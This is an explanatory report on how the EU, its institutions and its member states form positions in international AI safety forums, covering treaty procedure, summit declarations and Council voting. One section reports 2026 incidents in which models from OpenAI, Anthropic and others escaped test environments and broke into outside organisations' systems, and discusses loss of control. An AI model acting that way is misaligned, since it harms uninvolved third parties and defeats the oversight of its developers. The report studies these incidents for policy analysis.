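# The European Union, its member states and the AI summits in international AI regulation

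## Who speaks for Europe on AI safety, and where?

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 countries, its member states, which make some of their laws together and the rest nationally. Since 2023 it has taken part in a growing number of international talks on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through the systems' own behaviour. The EU has its own AI law, the AI Act of 2024, which includes duties for companies that provide the most capable models. It has no single representative in these talks, because several EU institutions have some claim to speak for it, the member states keep their own foreign ministries, and who takes part depends on the forum.

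### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, enforces many of them, and represents the EU abroad in most fields outside foreign and security policy. The Council of the EU, usually called "the Council", brings together ministers from the national governments, who adopt laws and authorise international negotiations. The European Council is a separate body in which the heads of state or government set the EU's political direction but do not pass laws. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, decides on most laws jointly with the Council and must consent to most treaties before the EU can join them.

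The presidency of the Council rotates among the member states every six months. Ireland holds it until the end of 2026, and Lithuania follows. Ministers and officials from the presiding country chair most Council meetings and the working groups beneath them, so they have some say over what is discussed and when, but no extra vote. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, runs the EU's delegations in foreign capitals and at the United Nations. It works under the High Representative for foreign policy, Kaja Kallas.

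The AI Office is the newest of these bodies and the one with the technical staff. It is part of the Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. In CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), an interview with a Washington think tank, Sioli said the office's job included carrying out the AI Act, international engagement and helping Europe develop its own AI. At least three of the office's six units worked on policy and funding for research and innovation. So the officials who bring the EU's safety expertise to international meetings work alongside, and may well be outnumbered by, colleagues whose task is to get more AI built and used in Europe. Sioli sees no conflict between these aims, arguing that people only adopt technology they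 trust.

Who speaks for Europe varies by forum. The presidents of the Commission and the European Council, Ursula von der Leyen and António Costa, speak at G7 summits. The EU's delegation usually speaks at the UN in New York, and someone from the AI Office speaks in technical meetings on model testing. Under the EU treaties, who may speak depends on the subject. AI fits this division badly because an advanced model is a product on the European market, and so an EU matter, but may also be a tool for attacking a power grid, and national security remains a matter for each member state.

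### What the talks are about

Most of the safety talks concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. The near equivalent in European law is what Sioli called general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers have extra obligations. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the four biggest AI labs as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division, none of which has its headquarters in the EU. Sioli did name the French company Mistral among the leading providers, but European diplomats are mostly negotiating about models built by companies based outside the EU.

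Diplomats usually discuss three kinds of danger from AI, which are misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Misuse means using a model to do harm on purpose, and the standard examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. An accident is unintended harm that happens because a system failed or its users relied on it where they should not have. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The categories overlap in practice. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software and the internet) breaks into a company's network during a test, that is an accident from the developer's point of view and possibly also an early case of lost control.

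Von der Leyen raised the gravest version of this worry early, quoting in her 2023 State of the Union address a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Csernatoni (2024) asked whose interests such stories of catastrophe serve and wanted more concrete evidence before policy followed them. That was a fair request in March 2024, when there was little such evidence.

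### The forums

Governments work on AI internationally through at least six forums, and no single organisation is in charge. The forums overlap in membership but differ a good deal in what they can produce.

| Forum | Who belongs | Does the EU have its own seat? | Do the results bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series (Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026; Geneva to follow in 2027) | Governments that the host invites, along with companies and researchers | Yes, beside the member states that attend | No |
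| United Nations | 193 states | Observer: its diplomats may speak and make proposals but not vote | General Assembly resolutions do not; a treaty would bind the states that ratify it |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US | Yes, though the EU is not one of the seven | No |
| OECD, an organisation for economic cooperation | Mostly high-income democracies, including most EU member states | The Commission takes part without a vote | Its AI principles do not |
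| Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU | 46 European countries, including all 27 EU member states | Not a member, but it can join treaties | Its AI convention of 2024 is a treaty and, once in force, binds those that ratify it |
| Network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models | About ten governments, including the US, the UK and Japan | Yes, through the AI Office | No; members compare methods and test models together |

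Only two of the six, the AI summits and the UN, regularly include both the United States and China, and neither has produced a binding agreement on frontier AI. The Council of Europe has a treaty, but the Chinese government has no part in it. This gap between the forums where the two leading AI powers meet and those where governments write binding text shapes much of what European diplomats can hope to achieve.

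Some member states also have their own seats alongside the EU. France, Germany and Italy sit in the G7 with the EU, while only the EU represents the other 24 member states there. France has its own place in the network of AI safety institutes too, and the French government, not the EU, hosted the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

### Why AI safety moved up the agenda in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. In response, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test transcripts and reported that three of its models had reached the systems of three outside organisations, according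 to *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Two of the organisations were unaware of this until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen sensitive information.

Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case at Anthropic in September. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, the analyst Dylan Welch wrote that Google's Gemini and the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi-K3 had also acted outside the intended scope of their safety tests. Welch also linked to a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website.

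The damage was small, but these events became a matter for diplomats because the victims were outsiders who had agreed to nothing, and because the cases came from several companies and from both of the leading AI countries. The UN panel of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly published its first thematic brief on the OpenAI case on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Its members warned that a local failure could spread across national borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. Two days later the Security Council met to discuss AI and international security.

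The meaning of the incidents is disputed. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this turns a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and lets the company off too lightly, when the law already has ways of holding companies liable. The two sides partly agree, since the panel's own first lesson is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. But OpenAI, which at first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, has since concluded that its models turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, which supports Bengio's reading.

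Which of the two readings is right matters for diplomacy. If careless companies are the whole problem, the EU can deal with most of it because it has a regulator with power over them, but if the cause lies in training methods that labs everywhere use, no single regulator can reach all of it. The Commission has started with what it can reach, sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, partly to learn whether the breaches had hit any organisation in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happens during internal testing.

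### The argument over pacing

The incidents also changed what company leaders were willing to say in public. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. They reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

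On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. The second was his own forecast, based on the harmless Hugging Face break-in, that a more capable group of agents with the same flaws might take over much of the internet's machinery within 6 to 12 months. Under his plan, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. The plan has three steps. Evaluators from independent organisations would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would adopt common standards and limits on speed, and the US and other democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

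Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered instead that each lab should look after the safety of its own models, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that market forces made new laws unnecessary (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed pacing but insisted that a handful of companies must not control it and that other countries and academic researchers needed a role.

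Some of the critics doubted the motive. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that this was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies already in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race is dangerous but asked why the firm that was winning it should write the rules. Anthropic has since taken some steps without waiting for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation in November and described the company's voluntary actions towards them. The principles include testing and auditing, and a speed limit meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through them one by one in *On Dario’s Second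 Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the company chose both the principles and the steps, so Karpf's question about who should decide remains unanswered.

The harder objection, most of which Amodei concedes, is that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Pacing among democracies can therefore last only as long as that lead, and a longer slowdown needs some arrangement with Beijing. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one in China was having a comparable change of heart. Ten days later, Welch described leading voices in both countries discussing how, or whether, to slow down. Both accounts can be true, since people can discuss a slowdown without wanting one. President Trump rejected the calls to slow frontier development, even though his administration runs a nominally voluntary review of new models before their release. He and the Chinese leader,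 Xi Jinping, were due to meet in the week of the UN brief, with AI one of many items on the agenda.

Europe hardly features in any of this. The employees addressed their request to Washington, and the governments in Amodei's third step are "the US and other democratic governments". Whether that matters depends on what one wants from Europe, and people often conflate three questions about this that can have quite different answers.

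Csernatoni listed a unified foreign policy stance on AI among the things the EU's influence would depend on. Agreeing on one takes work, because 27 governments, several institutions and many lobbyists are involved.

Another question is whether the forums turn anyone's position into rules. Even a united EU could spend years on declarations that no company has to follow. A forum may also produce something useful from a proposal that had little to do with Europe.

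Another open question is whether Europe can mediate between the United States and China. A mediator is a third party that both sides accept and that helps them reach an agreement it cannot impose. A strong common position might help Europe do this, or it might get in the way, because a government with firm demands of its own and pending investigations against American companies is not an obvious mediator.

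## How does the EU agree on a common position?

A common position is a position that the member states and the EU institutions have agreed to take in an international forum. How they agree on it depends mostly on whether the resulting text will be legally binding. For treaties, the EU has a written procedure with fixed steps and a vote in the European Parliament. For summit declarations and similar texts, which create political expectations but no legal duties, the EU's founding treaties contain no procedure, and the institutions settled on one only after a lawsuit. Almost everything governments have agreed on frontier AI so far lacks legal force. This section still starts with the treaty procedure because the division of roles in the informal practice is based on it.

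### The steps of a treaty

The rules are in Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU. The TFEU and the Treaty on European Union (TEU) are the EU's two main treaties.

The Commission first recommends that the Council open negotiations, unless the planned agreement is wholly or mainly about foreign and security policy, in which case the High Representative does so. The Council decides whether to authorise talks, names the negotiator where necessary, and may attach directives on what the negotiator should try to achieve. The authorisation and directives together make up the mandate, which Parliament cannot grant. On 12 November 2026, members of Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that called for, among other things, an international agreement on technologies that matter for global security, according to The Brussels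 Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution puts some pressure on the Commission but does not oblige it to recommend negotiations.

During the talks, the negotiator must consult a special committee of national officials if the Council has appointed one. The Council and the Commission have disagreed over how much consultation this requires. Delgado (2015) recounts that when the Council asked for an update on talks with Switzerland about linking carbon markets, the Commission referred it to the website of the Swiss environment office. The Council wrote stricter terms into a similar mandate for talks with Australia, and the Commission challenged them in court. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the reporting duties but ruled that neither the committee nor the Council could impose binding negotiating positions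 during the talks. Governments can therefore follow the talks closely and complain, but their formal power is limited to the start and end of the process.

Once negotiators have agreed on a text, the Council decides whether the EU should sign it. Signing alone does not make the EU a party, though the Council may agree to apply the text provisionally. Parliament must then consent if the agreement covers a field in which Parliament and the Council make laws jointly, as they did with the AI Act. Parliament can approve or reject the text but cannot amend it. Finally, the Council adopts a decision "concluding" the agreement, and the EU can ratify it. Agreements purely about foreign and security policy do not need Parliament's consent.

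Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the agreement or the treaties are changed. In December 2014 such a finding stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights, and the negotiators had to resume their work.

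### Counting the votes

The Council acts by qualified majority throughout this procedure unless the subject requires unanimity. For a Commission proposal, a qualified majority means at least 55% of the member states, which is 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a decision, but only if there are at least four of them.

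France, Germany and Italy could plausibly oppose signing an agreement on frontier AI, since they signed a joint paper against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, Germany had 83.6 million people at the start of 2025, France 68.6 million and Italy 58.9 million. Their combined 211.1 million was about 47% of the EU's 450.4 million. If all three opposed the agreement, the other 24 states would represent only 53% of the population. The population test requires 65%, so on that test alone the decision would fail.

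A proposal still passes if only France, Germany and Italy oppose it. Under the TEU, a blocking minority must include at least four Council members; otherwise the qualified majority counts as reached. The three therefore need a fourth state of any size, even Malta, which has fewer than 600,000 people. France and Germany without Italy have just under 34% of the EU's population, so they need two partners with about 5.5 million people between them, such as Slovakia and Slovenia.

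An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so a government can help block a proposal without openly opposing it. In practice, ministers and diplomats try hard to avoid outvoting anyone, and the vote count matters mainly because everyone knows which governments could block one.

Unanimity applies when an agreement covers a field in which the EU's internal decisions also need it. For AI, the important field is foreign and security policy. A treaty about what companies must do before putting a model on the market would normally need a qualified majority. An agreement mainly about international security, or a diplomatic statement criticising another government, would need unanimity among the 27 member states, though an abstention would not block it. Association agreements, which tie a country closely to the EU, also need unanimity. The European Council normally works by consensus, so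 any instruction from the national leaders also needs everyone's agreement.

### Which subjects belong to the EU

Before a vote, lawyers must establish that the EU has competence, meaning the legal power to act, in the field under negotiation. Competence may belong to the EU alone, to the member states alone or to both. Where both have it, the result is usually a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and every member state join separately, each through its own ratification procedure. This can take many years. The EU and Canada signed a mixed trade agreement in 2016, and several member states had still not ratified it eight years later. Where the EU has exclusive competence, it joins alone and no national ratification is needed.

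Article 3(2) TFEU gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement in three situations. The relevant one for AI is when the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". This rule originated in a dispute over lorry drivers' working hours and rest periods, which the European Community, the EU's forerunner, regulated in 1969. Its six member states were also renegotiating a wider European agreement on the subject, known by its French initials as AETR, and in 1970 the Council decided that the governments would finish those talks themselves. The Commission sued. In the AETR judgment of 1971 (Case 22/70), the Court held that once the Community has laid down common rules, the member states lose the right, individually or even collectively, to take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules. Otherwise a government could make commitments to other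 countries that contradicted Community law. The Commission still lost the case, because the talks were so far advanced that changing negotiators might have made them fail.

Under AETR, the EU's power to make treaties grows as it passes laws. Before the AI Act, for example, a national government could have signed a treaty on what developers must document about their models, but the EU now has its own rules on that. Ministers explicitly accepted this reasoning in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), by which the EU concluded the first treaty on AI. The AI Act rests largely on full harmonisation, meaning that member states may not set stricter or looser rules on what it covers. The treaty and the Act coincide "to a large extent", so the treaty may affect common rules and only the EU should join it. The overlap does not have to be complete. The Act's detail therefore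 helps the EU abroad, because the more of a subject the Act regulates, the harder it is for a national government to argue that a treaty on that subject leaves EU law untouched.

It is less certain how far this extends, because the same decision requires lawyers to assess the division of powers afresh for any future agreement on AI, based on its particular features. Governments seem to have included this requirement to avoid setting a precedent. A treaty limiting the pace of AI development would be a hard case, because the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not limit how fast a company may build its next model. One could argue that such a limit affects the existing duties, or that it is a new subject on which the member states may still negotiate for themselves.

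National security is excluded from this process because Article 4(2) TEU makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively national security purposes. The 2026 decision instructs the Commission to refrain even from discussing national security uses of AI in meetings of the treaty's parties. This division is awkward for frontier AI. An EU official may negotiate about the tests a company must run before selling a model that can find software flaws, but each member state decides how its own intelligence service uses the same model.

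### The AI convention as a worked case

The 2024 framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is so far the only AI treaty to have gone through every step of Article 218.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission recommends negotiations | 18 August 2022 |
| Council grants the mandate | 21 November 2022 |
| Negotiations end and the Council of Europe adopts the text | 17 May 2024 |
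| Council approves the EU's signature | 28 August 2024 |
| EU signs | 5 September 2024 |
| Commission proposes conclusion | 3 June 2025 |
| Parliament consents | 11 March 2026 |
| Council concludes the treaty for the EU | 21 April 2026 |
| EU ratifies | 15 May 2026 |

The EU took three months to agree on a mandate to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention. The European Commission's *Authorisation of the opening of negotiations for a Council of Europe convention* (2022) was a short draft with the directives in an annex and a blank where the Council was to name the special committee. In October, the Czech presidency circulated a compromise with two options in the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Ministers then adopted the final version in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). The AI Act was still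 a proposal at that point, so the Commission was negotiating a treaty and a law on the same subject at the same time.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover the public and private sectors by default, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* The US government wanted it to cover public bodies, and companies only where a country chose to add them. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. The Commission then proposed covering companies unless a country opted out. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that a plenary meeting still failed to settle the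 matter.

The final text requires each party to address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking other appropriate measures. Each party must declare which option it has chosen. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU and Norway will apply the obligations to private actors (the EU through the AI Act), while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU thus kept its existing rules for its own companies but gave way on how other parties treat theirs. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. The concession got the US to sign, but the US has not ratified the treaty, so its signature has not brought any American companies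 under it.

The EU was among those narrowing the treaty's scope on national security. In June 2023 the draft already excluded defence, and governments were discussing a wider exemption for national security, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023). Digital Watch attributed the exemptions partly to the Commission's wish to align the treaty with the AI Act. The Commission had little choice, because under Article 4(2) it had no power to make promises about the work of 27 national security services.

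The Council approved signature by written procedure, in which governments vote by email instead of meeting. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024) records that twenty-four delegations voted in favour. The remaining three were too few to block it under the four-state rule. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, signed for the EU, and Eunews quoted von der Leyen as saying that the European AI Act was going global.

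Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, so it was not in force. According to Wikipedia's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it takes effect three months or a little more after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. Because only the EU is supposed to join, and not its 27 member states, the three have to come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or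 the UK. The EU's exclusive competence therefore makes 27 national ratifications unnecessary, but also makes it harder for the treaty to take effect.

The EU may also have fewer votes if it joins the treaty without its member states. It wants 27 votes in the conference of the parties, which will interpret the treaty and consider amendments. Under the 2026 decision, the Commission is asked to propose letting the member states join alongside the EU if it cannot get those votes. In either case, each member state may send one representative with the EU delegation, and the Council is to take part in forming every position.

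### Texts that bind nobody

Article 218 does not apply to a declaration with no legal force. The Commission and the Council disagreed for years about whether the Commission could sign such a text on its own authority, until a court case over Swiss payments settled the question. Switzerland had agreed to contribute money to poorer EU countries in return for access to the enlarged European market. When Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the Commission negotiated an addendum that added 45 million Swiss francs for Croatia, and two commissioners signed it without going back to the Council. The Council sued, and ten member states intervened on its side.

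In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Council v Commission* (2016), the Commission argued, reasonably enough, that signing the text only carried out a policy the Council had already made. It said that the Council had asked it to hold the talks, that the result matched what the Council wanted, and that the text was not binding. It also relied on the TEU, which gives it the job of representing the EU abroad outside foreign and security policy.

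The judges disagreed. They reasoned that signing a text requires judging whether it still serves the EU's interests, which nobody can do when talks open because the final wording does not yet exist. The decision to sign is therefore policymaking, which belongs to the Council, whether or not the text is binding. Even a text that matches the mandate exactly has to go back to the Council for approval. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new one could replace it, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland.

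In *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council of the EU's lawyers concluded that the Commission needs explicit approval twice, once to open negotiations and again to sign. They apply this to texts agreed with one country or many, including those issued in the name of a single institution or department. This matters for the AI Office, which works with foreign safety institutes and might otherwise assume it can agree joint statements without approval. But the Council won the case, and this is its own side's reading of the judgment. The Court directly decided only the question of signature. The lawyers inferred the need for approval to open negotiations, on weaker grounds, from the Court's reference to the decision to open talks.

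In practice, the lawyers' reading has prevailed. The secretaries-general of the Commission, the Council and the EU's diplomatic service agreed on administrative arrangements. The Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) presents them as a way to get texts to the Council in time. Officials now speak of a first and a second step.

### How summit texts get through

The EU quickly approved the declaration of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On Friday 27 October, the member states' ambassadors in Brussels agreed to use a written procedure. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) asked governments to vote yes or no by five o'clock on Monday. The same vote authorised negotiations on the text and endorsed it. All delegations voted in favour, according to the Council of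 the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023).

The process for the Seoul summit was similar. The Commission asked for approval on 8 May 2024, less than two weeks before the summit, and explained that the organisers had been late in telling it that they wanted documents signed. National officials discussed three drafts that same day in the Council's working party on telecommunications. One was the statement of intent that led to the network of AI safety institutes, so the Council had a say in the technical work from the start. The final versions followed five days later, and the Council was due to approve them on 21 May, the day the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) also proposed allowing last-minute changes that did not affect the substance and intent of the EU's positions. Negotiators need this flexibility because dozens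 of other governments may still be editing the text.

The EU came closer to following the intended procedure for the Paris summit of February 2025. The Commission announced its plans the previous November, and on 2 December a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers authorised it to negotiate (any group of ministers can pass an item for the whole Council). The working party saw drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and could send written comments. The final text arrived on 4 February, six days before the summit, and the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) asked the ambassadors to put it to a written vote. The timing may have been better because a member state was hosting this time, though the Commission had also had two earlier summits to learn from.

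For the 2026 New Delhi summit, governments received the text on 13 February, again six days before the EU was due to endorse it, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The number of participating countries was still blank. Sometimes the Council approves a declaration only after the meeting has ended. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works on AI policy, held a ministerial meeting in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024, and the Council approved its declaration on 19 December, according to another notice titled *End of written procedure* (Council of the EU, 2024).

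The Commission revised the Seoul and Paris texts after hearing from the member states, but these notes do not list the revisions, so it is hard to tell how much the member states change. The timetable suggests only that governments given three days and a yes-or-no question are unlikely to rewrite much, while three rounds of drafts in January gave them a real opportunity to do so. Even then, the host country drafts the text, and the EU is one of many participants asking for changes.

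Council approval covers only the EU's own endorsement. Member states that attend a summit can sign for themselves, and six did so at Bletchley Park. However, they are not entirely free to depart from the EU's position. In 2005 Sweden proposed a chemical for an international ban while the EU was holding back from doing so under a common strategy, and in 2010 the Court found that Sweden had breached its duty of sincere cooperation. The breach did not depend on a formal decision on a common position. But Sweden's proposal could have led to binding rules for the whole EU, so it is doubtful whether a government would breach the duty merely by saying something different at an AI summit.

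### Where the process is slow or breaks down

Negotiations on the AI convention under the EU mandate lasted 18 months, and ratification came 24 months after the final text. For most of that time, the content was not in dispute. The Commission waited nine months after signature before proposing conclusion. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) was drafted by July 2025, but ministers adopted it only the following April, after Parliament's vote. Amodei's September 2026 forecast about dangerous groups of AI agents covered the next 6 to 12 months, so a treaty that moved at this pace would come too late to address it.

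Article 218 allows a faster pace. In June 2016 the Commission proposed that the EU ratify the Paris climate agreement, and the EU had ratified it by early October because governments badly wanted to be among the parties when it took effect. In urgent situations, the Council and Parliament can also agree on a deadline for Parliament's consent. The AI convention's slow progress probably has more to do with how little anyone felt was at stake in finishing it.

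Disputes over powers cause a different kind of delay. The Swiss case took more than two and a half years, even though the Commission pointed out that the Council had no objection to the outcome of the talks. A new AI agreement that affected both the market and national security would lead to the same kind of dispute over who negotiates and who signs.

In foreign policy, a single government can stop the EU from making a statement, as Greece did in June 2017 when it blocked one on human rights in China at the UN Human Rights Council. If the Commission presented a position on frontier AI as a matter of product rules, the Council could outvote a single objecting government. But that government could block the same position if it became part of a diplomatic message to Washington or Beijing about security.

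## What do the member states want, and when do they act on their own?

Few EU governments have published a full account of what they want from international talks on AI safety. Their national AI strategies deal mostly with investment and skills. The best evidence of their views on frontier AI is what they have signed, what they fought over in the AI Act negotiations, and what their leaders have said in public. This evidence reveals a fair amount about France, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland, less about Spain, Ireland and Italy, and very little about Poland.

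### Where their interests differ

Some governments have a domestic AI company to protect. France has Mistral, which trains general-purpose models and would bear the cost of strict rules on them. Germany had hopes for Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that stopped competing with the largest American models in 2024. Most member states have no developer near the frontier, so strict duties for such developers cost them little directly. However, their businesses could lose out if American companies delayed or withheld products in Europe.

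All 27 countries depend on American technology, but their governments draw different conclusions. *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a note prepared for the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin in November 2026 listed reliance on overseas providers for computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. One possible conclusion is that Europe should avoid provoking the United States, which has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. Another, which French governments have long favoured, is that Europe needs its own suppliers. Ireland's position is especially delicate because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all run much of their European business from Dublin, and a handful of American companies pay a large share of the country's corporation tax.

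Ties with China vary just as much. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* in September, von der Leyen (2026) put the EU's trade deficit with China at €1 billion a day and said the EU depends on China for more than 80% of its supply of many critical raw materials. German carmakers have large businesses in China, while Spain and Hungary have courted Chinese battery factories. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and successive American administrations have pressed Dutch governments to restrict sales of these machines to China. These ties may well affect how governments privately approach safety talks that include Beijing, but their public statements on frontier AI hardly show it.

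A member state's security worries are also a poor guide to its position. Finland and Poland both border Russia and rely on NATO, yet Finland's president helped to launch the main European initiative on frontier AI in 2026, and Poland was not among the first to sign it. A government that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks has reason to want controls on the most capable models, but if it depends on American protection, it also has reason not to annoy an administration that dislikes such controls.

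Governments also disagree about what AI law should regulate. Some want rules for particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Others want rules for the models themselves, because a model can have dangerous capabilities before anyone decides how to use it. International talks on frontier AI are mostly about models. In November 2023 the EU's three largest countries tried to keep binding rules for models out of European law.

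### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and based its rules on how AI is used. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for the developers of foundation models, then the usual term for what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Officials from Spain, which held the Council presidency that autumn, worked on a tiered compromise, with some duties for all such models and more for the most powerful ones. By late October the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on it. Then, at a technical meeting on 10 November, French, German and Italian officials opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's side broke off the meeting.

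The three governments soon set out their alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in a short joint paper. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. A European AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce some later if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

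They mainly argued that the risks lie in how AI is used rather than in the technology, so a law about risk should deal with uses. They also warned against imposing untested rules on a young industry. Industrial policy clearly played a part. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, argued that Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to compete with the world's best. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were raising large sums from investors at the time, and Mistral was among the companies lobbying for lighter rules.

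The three governments' argument for regulating uses is weak for the most capable models. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model has no practical way to find out whether that model could help someone attack a power grid, and cannot retrain it if it could. Only the developer can do both, but under the governments' plan the legal duties would have fallen mainly on firms like the small one. The governments' argument about timing was better, because in late 2023 nobody had settled on good methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, and detailed requirements would soon have become outdated.

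On 8 December 2023, negotiators reached a deal that kept binding duties for models. Under the final law, all providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document their models and inform the companies that build on them, though the Act exempts many open-source providers from these last two duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which very few models had reached at the time.

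| Question | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Are there legal duties for model developers? | Only to publish a model card | Yes, with more for models that pose systemic risk |
| Do the most powerful models face extra rules? | No | Yes |
| What role do codes play? | They set the rules | Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the law |
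| Are there penalties? | Not at first | Yes, the Commission can fine providers |

The three governments accepted this outcome. President Emmanuel Macron of France complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, and France was among the last to agree, but the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024.

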